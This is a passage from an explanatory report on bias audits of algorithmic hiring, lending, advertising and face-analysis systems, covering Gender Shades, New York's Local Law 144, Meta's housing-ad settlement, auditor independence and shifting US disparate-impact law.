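Weighting gives the right answer in the first case, because race makes no difference within a district. In the second case, it gives a gap of 7.2 points instead of 20 and an impact ratio of 0.87 instead of 0.67, so the employer would pass the four-fifths rule despite discriminating directly by race. Assigning the most likely race exaggerates the gap in the first case and understates it in the second.

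The auditor cannot distinguish the two cases using only districts and decisions, and more records of the same kind do not help. Asking a random sample of applicants for their race would show how large the error is, if enough of them answer. Bommasani and colleagues did not try to estimate missing races and had no access to applicants' names.

### What each kind of access can establish

Auditors may also be able to send queries to a model, inspect its code or read its documentation.

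| Access | What it can establish | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded decisions | How each group fared in practice | Whether the model, the staff or differences between applicants caused a gap |
| Queries | How the model responds to cases that the auditor chooses | How real applicants fare, unless the auditor has their data |
| Code and model | Which inputs the model uses and whether the developer's checks run as described | Whether those checks work for real applicants |
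| Documentation | What the developer intended, tested and knew | Whether staff followed the documented process |

Recorded decisions are more informative if they include applicants' qualifications. Ferrara describes a method for auditing rankings produced by a hidden formula. The auditor uses the legitimate features to predict both the ranking and the protected attribute, then tests whether the two sets of prediction errors are related. If they are, the legitimate features do not fully explain the gap between groups in the ranking. The result depends on which features the auditor accepts as legitimate.

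Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the model. The answers come from the model itself, so nobody can attribute them to staff or to a change in applicants. Auditors can also query a model before deployment, without the company revealing its code. Bommasani and colleagues used this access, through pymetrics, to score a random sample of applicants on 495 models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them, so even people rejected everywhere they had applied would have passed some other model.

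Querying a model cannot show what its developers intended or whether they followed good practice, as Cen and Alur acknowledge. Access to the model's workings can reveal more. In another method that Ferrara describes, the auditor calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict people's group from those contributions. If the predictions are better than chance, the features affect the groups differently, even if the overall selection rates are equal. This test is demanding, since a model could fail it just because incomes differ between groups.

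Even extensive access depends on the company's cooperation. Wilson and colleagues had to assume that the code and data they received were representative of what pymetrics used, and they watched staff build and deploy a model as a partial check. A company that decides which models, records and questions the auditor may examine can shape the result without falsifying anything.

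## Under what conditions do audits change anything?

An auditor can measure a gap between groups, but usually only the organisation that runs the model can close it. The organisation is more likely to do so if the fix takes little money or effort, or if someone can impose consequences for refusing. The effect of audits of face analysis, hiring software, housing advertisements, factories, DNA software and social media depended heavily on who picked the auditor, what the auditor had to report and who could act on the result.

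### Face analysis before and after Gender Shades

In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of three commercial services that classified faces in photographs as male or female. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each person's sex and skin type, and sent the photographs to each service, as any customer could. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named.

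| Company | Named in the original audit | Error for darker-skinned women, before and after | Overall error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% → 1.5% | 6.2% → 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% → 4.1% | 9.9% → 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% → 17.0% | 12.1% → 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | not tested → 31.4% | not tested → 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | not tested → 22.5% | not tested → 6.6% |

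For lighter-skinned men, no service's error rate reached 1% in either test.

Buolamwini and Gebru did not choose the companies at random, and they did not test Amazon or Kairos in the original audit, so nobody can subtract the unnamed companies' progress from that of the named ones, as Liu did with Chicago and its suburbs. The named companies may have been planning new versions anyway. But their errors fell most for darker-skinned women, the group that the audit had singled out, and in August 2018 the unnamed companies' error rates for those women were about as high as the named companies' had been in the original audit. Publicity probably explains much of the difference. The improvement may be smaller on other photographs, because the companies knew which test their critics would use.

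The named companies also had little to lose by fixing the problem, because new training data and a new model made their products more accurate for every group.

UK police had a harder choice, because making their face searches less biased also produced fewer possible matches. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software they use to search a national database of custody photographs. At one setting, a search for someone who was not in the database wrongly produced a match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. In December 2025, The Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported that police chiefs, on learning of the bias in 2024, had raised the similarity score required for a match. This greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches producing a possible match from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs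 reversed the change a month later. The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm. Searching a database is a different task from guessing someone's sex, so we cannot tell from these figures whether face analysis in general has improved since 2018, but large disparities persisted in a system in daily use.

### New York's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

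If a tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate; if it gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then uses these rates to calculate impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied and may keep using the tool, although doing so may break other discrimination laws.

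A ratio based on the median score can hide disparities in who gets an interview. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 200, who include 130 men and 70 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.54.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 267 of these employers had open jobs under New York's jurisdiction, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, and the students found 14 audits and 12 notices among them. The students spent at most half an hour on each employer, so they may have missed some audits or notices.

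Nobody can tell how many of the employers that posted no audit broke New York City's Local Law 144. The law covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its own decisions. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", in which a missing audit may mean that the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply, has hidden the report deep in its website, or is ignoring the law.

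Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. At the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs $547,500 a year. A published audit with a low ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs far more.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit from the law's first 16 months. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex.

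Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of the published ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because each report contains many ratios. The 13 distinct reports in the earlier study contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 71% of such reports would contain at least one low ratio. Some low ratios will be chance results in small groups, and the law does not require a significance test that would identify them.

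Most of the published audits lacked some applicants' race or sex, and in several the people with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *s* of a group's *a* known applicants succeeded and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x).

The lower limit assumes that everyone with missing data belonged to the group and was rejected, and the upper limit assumes that they were all selected instead. Suppose a tool selects 90 of 200 Black applicants, the most selected group has a rate of 50%, and another 100 applicants did not state their race. The published ratio is 0.9, but the true one could be from 0.6 to 1.27. Across the audits that disclosed enough information, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8 under the lower limit's extreme assumption. The figure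 fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that people with missing data belonged to each group in the same proportions as everyone else.

Some audits did not measure the tool's effects on real applicants. The law allows "test data" if an employer has too few records, and 16% of reports relied on it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which would produce roughly equal rates for every group no matter how biased the tool was. The law also allows auditors to pool data from many employers, the practice that hid adverse impact in individual positions at pymetrics. Four companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, appear to have published results from the same underlying analyses of tools sold by the vendor HireVue. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

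### What auditors told researchers

In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists during the law's first six months. The main practical difficulty was getting data. The law puts its duties on employers, but the software vendor often holds the records. One auditor described having to be aggressive with a vendor to obtain them, and others found that confidentiality agreements hindered access.

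When auditors did get data, they had wide discretion over which records to use. One said that a bad-faith auditor could easily choose rows that gave excellent results. A client with no data on sex had assumed an even split between men and women because the US population is split roughly that way. Other clients argued that a company that did not collect data on race or sex could not be biased. Auditors also reported that colleagues were inferring race from names, which the rules forbid.

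The law defines independence just as loosely. It bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the tool, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. Many auditors worked for companies they already knew. Some sold their clients advice on fixing the problems they found, while others thought an auditor should not both advise a client and judge it. Some employers had used another department of their own organisation as the auditor.

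The interviews also contain some evidence that audits help. One auditor said clients went from denying a problem to accepting it, and another said clients released more data after early results showed an issue. Some companies used the audit to improve their wider policies on AI. But these are auditors' accounts of their own services, and Groves and colleagues had no data on what happened to applicants afterwards.

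### Who checked the auditors?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law, and it received very few. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published a critical review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. On one call, staff told the caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

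The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's office reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison leaves out employers that should have published one but did not.

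Wright and colleagues had understood that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's office concluded that the department did have that power but rarely used it. The department blamed limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and more technical help, but declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the review had found. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.

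Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in January 2026. The early actions described in Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) concerned hidden fees, subscriptions, employment agencies and delivery workers' pay. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, still wrote that enforcement of Local Law 144 would tighten if the department carried out the recommendations. By November, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decisions were among its priorities. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The department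 is therefore better equipped to enforce the audit law than it was during the Comptroller's review, but that is not yet evidence that employers are changing their tools.

### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta faced a much stronger form of oversight. Advertisers on Facebook choose who is eligible to see an advertisement, but Meta's software decides which of those people see it. The US Justice Department alleged that this software discriminated in housing advertisements. Under a settlement in June 2022, Meta paid only $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act, but it also had to build a system to reduce the disparities. A court supervised the settlement, which ran until June 2026, and an outside reviewer checked whether Meta was meeting its targets.

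The targets limit "variance", the difference between the make-up of an advertisement's eligible audience and that of its actual audience. If women make up half of the eligible audience but account for 65% of the views, the variance is 15 points. By the end of 2023, Meta had to reduce variance to 10 points or less in 91.7% of covered housing advertisements for sex and in 81.0% for estimated race or ethnicity. Meta's system compares the two audiences while an advertisement is running and adjusts its bids so that more people from under-represented groups see it.

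In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues tested Meta's system for reducing discrimination in ad delivery. They bought real advertisements as ordinary customers, so they did not depend on Meta for data. The system reduced variance in delivery across demographic groups, but it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so a landlord with a fixed budget would reach fewer people.

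They also showed that Meta could meet the targets without giving anyone better access to housing. Suppose an advertisement is shown once each to 13,000 women and 7,000 men from an evenly divided audience. Meta could show it a second time to the same 7,000 men. Men would then account for 14,000 of 27,000 views, and the variance would fall from 15 points to about 2, although no additional man had seen the advertisement. Meta could also remove the variance entirely by levelling down, showing the advertisement to 6,000 fewer women. The settlement counts views instead of people and sets no minimum number of people an advertisement must reach.

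These examples show what the terms permit, not what Meta was found to have done. Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method of balancing the audience, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's. Meta's method therefore caused the extra cost, which was avoidable. The case shows that a court can make a large company change its model, but that the company has to improve only what the order measures.

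### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

The best evidence on independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as employers do in New York. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with 473 factories, about half of which they randomly assigned to a different system:

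1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, so a factory could not reward a favourable report.
3. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within a limit. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

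Factories were assigned to the new system at random, so the system almost certainly caused the change, but the experiment cannot show which of its four parts mattered most. A pollution reading also has a correct value that an engineer can check the same day, while two honest auditors might disagree about which applicants belong in a bias audit. The regulator could also fine or close a factory, and accurate information helped only where factories expected someone to act on it. In a related experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018, extra inspections did little to reduce average pollution because the regulator mostly reserved its penalties for extreme polluters.

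Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, propose that a regulator in New York repeat a small random sample of audits in depth, running the system alongside its developers to check that the data were genuine. Even rare checks can deter dishonesty if the penalty is large enough. Suppose an auditor would lose a client worth $20,000 by reporting a bad result, and the regulator re-examines 5% of audits and always detects a false one. The auditor would lose money on average by lying if the penalty exceeded $20,000 ÷ 0.05, or $400,000. Few small auditors could pay such a fine, but a ban from the market might have the same effect.

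### Audits that comply but miss the question

Even independent audits may be of little value if the standard lets auditors avoid the difficult part. Police laboratories in the United States use probabilistic genotyping software to analyse DNA from crime scenes, which is often a mixture from several people. The software estimates how much more probable the DNA results would be if a suspect had contributed to the mixture than if they had not. Each laboratory has to test the software before using it, and a national standard published in 2020 sets out what these tests should cover.

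*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined five test reports from four laboratories on STRmix, one of the two leading products, and found that all five could count as meeting the standard. Yet none of them established which samples the software can handle reliably, which is the main purpose of the tests.

The result depends partly on the analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. Two laboratories tested the software using the true number, which an analyst in a real case does not know. New York's laboratory used analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. The laboratory also claimed in its report that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain errors, but it had not tested this.

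Jin and colleagues deliberately read the standard as permissively as they could. Three of the reports predate it, and only one laboratory claimed to comply with it. The study therefore shows how little the standard requires, not that it made testing worse. Two of the five researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software. But the omissions matter in court, because a judge cannot enforce a limit that the laboratory never set. One federal judge counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the software's results, while other courts excluded results because the samples fell outside limits that a laboratory's own tests had established.

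The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to hire independent auditors every year, and the European Commission can act on their reports. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on three rules about recommendations, children and sensitive personal data. The auditors, from the accounting firms EY and KPMG, used methods designed for financial controls, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers.

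The Act bans advertising based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that a user is a minor. YouTube's auditors said they had confirmed that the platform classified minors and adults with reasonable accuracy, but gave no method or error rate. Meta's auditors accepted the age a user had entered as enough for reasonable certainty. TikTok's auditors admitted that they could not establish whether the controls over recommendations had worked throughout the year, because the system kept changing, and reached a negative conclusion. TikTok therefore received the worst result of the three, although its auditors were the most open about the limits of their evidence. The confidential versions of the reports may contain better evidence.

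Solarova and colleagues recommend creating test accounts that behave like real users and recording what the platform shows them. This resembles a correspondence test and can reveal what documents do not. Earlier researchers found that TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed certain accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

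### Which conditions mattered

| Case | Who chose the auditor | Who could act on the result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades | The researchers themselves | Customers, press and politicians | Errors fell sharply at the named companies |
| Local Law 144 | The employer | A city agency that rarely did | Few audits appeared, with no measured benefit to applicants |
| Meta | The company and the Justice Department together | A court | The measured disparity fell, but advertising cost more |
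| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, at random | The state regulator | False reports and pollution both fell |
| DNA software | The laboratory, which ran its own tests | Judges | The reports set no limits on use |
| Digital Services Act | The platform | The European Commission | Auditors applied the same rules inconsistently |

The cases rule out some simple answers, but they cannot show how much each condition contributes, because only the Gujarat experiment was randomised and the cases differ in many other ways.

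Publication is not always necessary. The reports in Gujarat went to a regulator, and the factories still reduced their pollution. The *Gender Shades* researchers had no legal power and relied on publicity. New York's law was meant to use both publicity and enforcement, but employers could hide their reports and the city rarely checked. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive that keeps old audits, because some employers had replaced the previous year's report with a new one at the same web address. An archive would help researchers and journalists, but applicants who need a job may not be able to avoid an employer with a poor result.

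The power to impose consequences matters most when a fix has serious drawbacks for the organization making it. Microsoft and IBM improved their products without being ordered to, but UK police abandoned a correction that reduced their leads, and Upstart never agreed to the amount of extra error its monitor would tolerate. In cases like the last two, publishing a finding is unlikely to be enough.

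A standard also needs a threshold that triggers action, such as Meta's 10-point limit, and must measure what people care about. New York has a formula but no such threshold. Meta had both, but its formula counted views instead of people. The written standard for DNA software set the right goal but let laboratories comply without reaching it.

Auditors can learn a great deal without special access, as the *Gender Shades* researchers and Imana and colleagues did as ordinary customers. New York's auditors had contracts with employers but still struggled to get records from vendors. Outsiders can test a service that anyone can buy, but they cannot see which real applicants an employer rejected. Seeing those rejections would require a law that puts duties on vendors as well as employers.

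Finally, auditors have to return when the system or the population changes. Raji and Buolamwini's second test measured the companies' improvement and also gave them a reason to improve. In New York, where audits are annual, Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of those successors appeared to reuse data from the same period, so they could not have detected a change. Even an annual audit that uses new data can be out of date if the market shifts, as in Cook County, or if a provider replaces the underlying language model.

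### Do audits lend respectability to harmful systems?

Some critics think that a weak audit is worse than none, because it lets an organisation say that someone has checked its system. Jin and colleagues call this "audit washing". New York provides several examples. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit's dashboard showed every result in green, although the audit used only test data. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when data on race or sex were missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case of that auditor failing a tool.

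Even a good audit of error rates, such as *Gender Shades*, is open to the objection that it assumes the system should exist. Some critics want the police to stop using face recognition altogether.

Supporters of audits can reply that critics know about these failures largely because auditors and laboratories had to keep written records. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the random scores and missing data only because employers had published their reports. The results of *Gender Shades* also strengthened the campaign against police use of face recognition. In June 2020, during protests over police violence, IBM withdrew from general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to US police. The protests were the immediate cause, but campaigners had been citing the audits for two years.

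This reply works only for audits that can end in an unfavourable conclusion. A regulator could require auditors to state which uses their evidence does not support, and forbid companies from advertising a "pass" when most of the data are missing. Jin and colleagues also recommend that standards specify minimum tests, and that people other than the laboratories help to write them. Defence lawyers, for example, would have a strong interest in knowing when the DNA software fails.

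### Do audits cost firms too much?

Employers and vendors have the opposite complaint. During the city's consultation on Local Law 144, vendors and hiring platforms called the proposed rules too broad and onerous, and lobbied for narrower definitions. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients often began by asking whether an audit was a good use of resources. The law does not make clear whether the daily fine applies to each tool, applicant or job advertisement, so an employer cannot easily calculate its risk. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers have stopped using such tools. That may not help applicants, because human recruiters can discriminate too and no law requires employers to publish audits of those recruiters' decisions. Connecticut lawmakers drew on New York's law for their own, which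 takes effect in October 2027, but theirs requires written notices to applicants and employees instead of audits.

Calculating the ratios that New York requires costs little, because an auditor with complete records can produce them all in a spreadsheet. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say their software does it for a fraction of the price of a manual audit, though they are advertising their own product. Most of the expense comes from finding records, negotiating with vendors and getting legal advice on whether the law applies. Clearer definitions and a requirement that vendors hand over data would reduce all three.

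But the complaint is partly right about New York. An employer there may pay every year for a report that is based on other companies' applicants, that few people read and that the city seldom checks. Fewer, deeper audits might achieve more for the same money. For example, vendors could automatically report selection rates for every position, and a regulator could choose auditors to examine the positions with the largest gaps and a random sample of the rest. Employers with small gaps would then rarely face a full audit, and no employer could choose its own auditor.

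## What does the law require, allow and forbid?

Most discrimination law predates fairness constraints on models, so courts and agencies have to work out how it applies to them. In the United States, one legal theory can give a company a reason to close a gap between groups, while another limits how it may do so. The European Union has a similar conflict, and its data-protection law also restricts the records a company needs to measure the gap.

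### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, for example when screening software subtracts points from women. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that excludes one group more than another without enough justification, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in a case about a power company whose diploma and test requirements kept out Black workers and had no proven connection with the jobs. In 1991, Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination.

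Cen and colleagues explain that plaintiffs usually challenge models under disparate impact because intent is hard to attribute to software. Some lawyers think a model that uses a protected attribute as an input should also be subject to disparate-treatment claims. Others have begun to consider such claims against language models that write out reasons for their decisions.

A disparate-impact case under Title VII has three steps:

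1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice produces substantially different results for different groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and serves a business necessity.
3. The plaintiff shows that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

A plaintiff who fails at the third step loses, no matter how large the gap is. Federal age-discrimination law is even more favorable to employers because it has no third step, and an employer can defend a gap by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

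### Why the two theories conflict

The made-up lender's impact ratio of 0.61 could expose it to a disparate-impact claim. If the lender responds by lowering the threshold for group B, an applicant from group A who just misses the old threshold can bring a disparate-treatment claim, because someone from group B with the same score got a loan.

The Supreme Court faced this conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates, and it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Court ruled for the firefighters who had passed. It held that an employer may discard results for this reason only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The majority added that employers may still consider how to design a test, before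 giving it, so that people of every race have a fair chance.

In June 2026, the Justice Department went much further when its Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, rest on an unconstitutional reading of the statute. The department argues that holding employers liable for unequal results, whatever their likely intent, pressures them to discriminate by race to avoid liability. Religion Clause (2026) quotes the opinion's three proposed limits: courts should presume that employment practices are job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary, plaintiffs should prove that the practice itself caused the unequal results, and any alternative should be equally effective for the employer.

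Former leaders of the agency replied that Supreme Court decisions over many years have let the two theories operate together. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they also objected that the department relied on Justice Scalia's solo opinion in *Ricci* and ignored how the majority had resolved the conflict.

The critics have the better argument about current law, since the three steps remain in the statute and the department's opinion does not bind courts. But if courts adopted the opinion's limits, most challenges to a model would fail at the second step, because almost any model trained to predict job performance has a plausible connection with the job.

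### Which remedies are lawful?

Group-specific thresholds carry the most legal risk of any remedy. The 1991 act that added disparate impact to Title VII also forbade employers to adjust test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. For employment tests, that rules out most of the post-processing described earlier. A lender that set thresholds by race would probably break the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A public agency would also have to satisfy the Constitution, and courts rarely accept racial classifications. A county therefore could not safely adopt the race-specific thresholds that Rodolfa and colleagues tested in Kansas. Estimating race from other features does not avoid the problem, because the decision would still depend on race. Federal law does, however, allow an employer to favour older workers over younger ones.

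Some scholars think the law is more permissive. Hellman argues that it does not forbid every use of race in an algorithm, and that a developer may use race to decide which other features are informative about each group. This argument applies better to a model that weights a short credit history differently for different groups than to one that sets a lower threshold for one group.

Explicit preferences have also lost much of their legal protection. Until 2026, employers that adopted a voluntary affirmative-action plan could defend themselves by showing that they had relied in good faith on 1979 guidelines. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) reports that this defence is gone. In lending, new federal rules restrict special-purpose credit programmes, which let lenders offer loans designed for disadvantaged groups.

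It is less clear whether a developer may use the protected attribute only in training. The finished model applies one rule to everyone, and changing an applicant's race on a form would not change the decision. Supporters can compare this with designing a fairer exam before anyone takes it, which *Ricci* allows. Opponents can reply that the developer chose the rule for its racial effects. A constrained model might give extra weight to living in a certain district mainly because more of group B live there, and a rejected applicant from group A could then argue that the district was a proxy for race. This objection is strongest when the added features don't help predict job performance or loan repayment, so a developer is safer if each feature can be justified apart from its racial effects.

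Choosing among equally accurate models is easier to defend. Unlike New Haven, the employer is not taking back decisions that people have already received, and the third step of the disparate-impact test assumes that employers can adopt less discriminatory practices. The remaining objection is that an employer who picks a model because of its results by race has still acted because of race. But on that view, an employer could hardly look for the alternatives that a court may later fault it for not using.

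The law is less clear about how close the models' performance must be. Cen and colleagues describe the standard as comparable performance without undue hardship for the employer. Under the Justice Department's "equally effective" standard, a plaintiff would need an alternative that performed at least as well as the original, so one like Upstart's Model 2, which performed slightly worse, would probably fail.

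Collecting more data carries the least risk of disparate treatment, because paying for more records of a group does not deny anyone a job or loan. The risk rises if collecting the data involves deciding who gets one. If a lender approved some risky applicants from group B to learn whether they would repay, but did not do the same for group A, it would in effect be using a group-specific threshold. Collecting data is also harder for lenders because federal rules, with some exceptions, stop them from asking about race on applications for credit other than mortgages.

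### Federal agencies abandon disparate impact

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 against disparate-impact liability in April 2025. An executive order can stop agencies from enforcing a statute, although it cannot repeal one. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says the order directs the EEOC to remove disparate impact from its enforcement work, including by dismissing cases, which makes it hard for the agency to act against technology that discriminates unintentionally.

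A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). Two fair-housing groups and two consultancies had already sued in May, arguing that the Bureau had exceeded its authority (Orrick, *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

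Disparate-impact liability still applies under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq. Mortgage applicants can therefore still bring disparate-impact claims under federal law. The Act doesn't cover most unsecured personal loans, such as those on Upstart's platform, so applicants for them may have to rely on state law unless the challenges to the new rule succeed.

Other agencies have followed. In July 2026, the Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and will treat school policies that harm one group more than others as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August, arguing that they exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race, as Law360's *FTC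 Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports.

The EEOC also plans to withdraw the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan went to the White House for review in October 2026. The agency's agenda had projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree. Employers would lose a familiar test, but Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) stresses that they could still be liable under the statute.

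### What the states require

Several states are moving in the opposite direction, at least in employment. Under an Illinois law in force since January 2026, employers commit a civil-rights violation if their use of AI in employment decisions has a discriminatory effect. Cunningham and Witt explain that the law also forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups and requires them to tell employees when they use AI. In June, the state postponed its detailed rules on these notices. The ban on zip codes could also prohibit a well-meant fairness constraint that works by favouring certain districts.

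California's regulators say that existing discrimination law applies fully to automated hiring decisions, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). State regulations in force since October 2025 require employers to keep data from these systems for four years and let courts consider whether an employer tested for bias. Connecticut's new law will also allow evidence of testing, but employers will not be able to defend themselves by saying that a tool made the decision.

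Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies to assess a high-risk system's impact when they deployed it, every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change. In May 2026, before those duties applied, the state replaced the act with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Liu notes that the new act drops the impact assessments and risk-management duties and relies instead on notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions and human review. These may help someone correct a mistake in their own case, but an explanation doesn't show an applicant how the system treats other people.

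States can also enforce disparate-impact law. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million after the Massachusetts attorney general alleged that its model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, partly by using the average default rate at their colleges. But state rules now face the same objection that the Justice Department raised. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued after New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Lenders could often comply by choosing a different model for everyone, so their argument is strongest where no alternative model would comply.

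### *Mobley v. Workday*

With federal agencies withdrawing, much of the enforcement now depends on private suits. In one, a settlement approved in November 2024 requires the tenant-screening company SafeRent to have a third party validate any new screening score before using it. The most closely watched case over hiring software is still undecided.

Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to manage job applications, for discrimination by race, age and disability. Four other applicants over 40 joined the case. They allege that they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview, according to the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* that the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued in May 2025. The order let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.

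Workday argues that it only supplies software and that employers make the decisions. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law to continue. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, this law can make a vendor directly liable for its own part in a discriminatory decision, even if the applicant lives in another state. If the plaintiffs win on this point, vendors will have a reason to fix their models that New York's audit law does not give them, because that law places its duties on employers.

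Workday told HR Dive that its recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That is a good defense against a claim of disparate treatment but a weak one against a claim of disparate impact, because other features can serve as proxies for all three.

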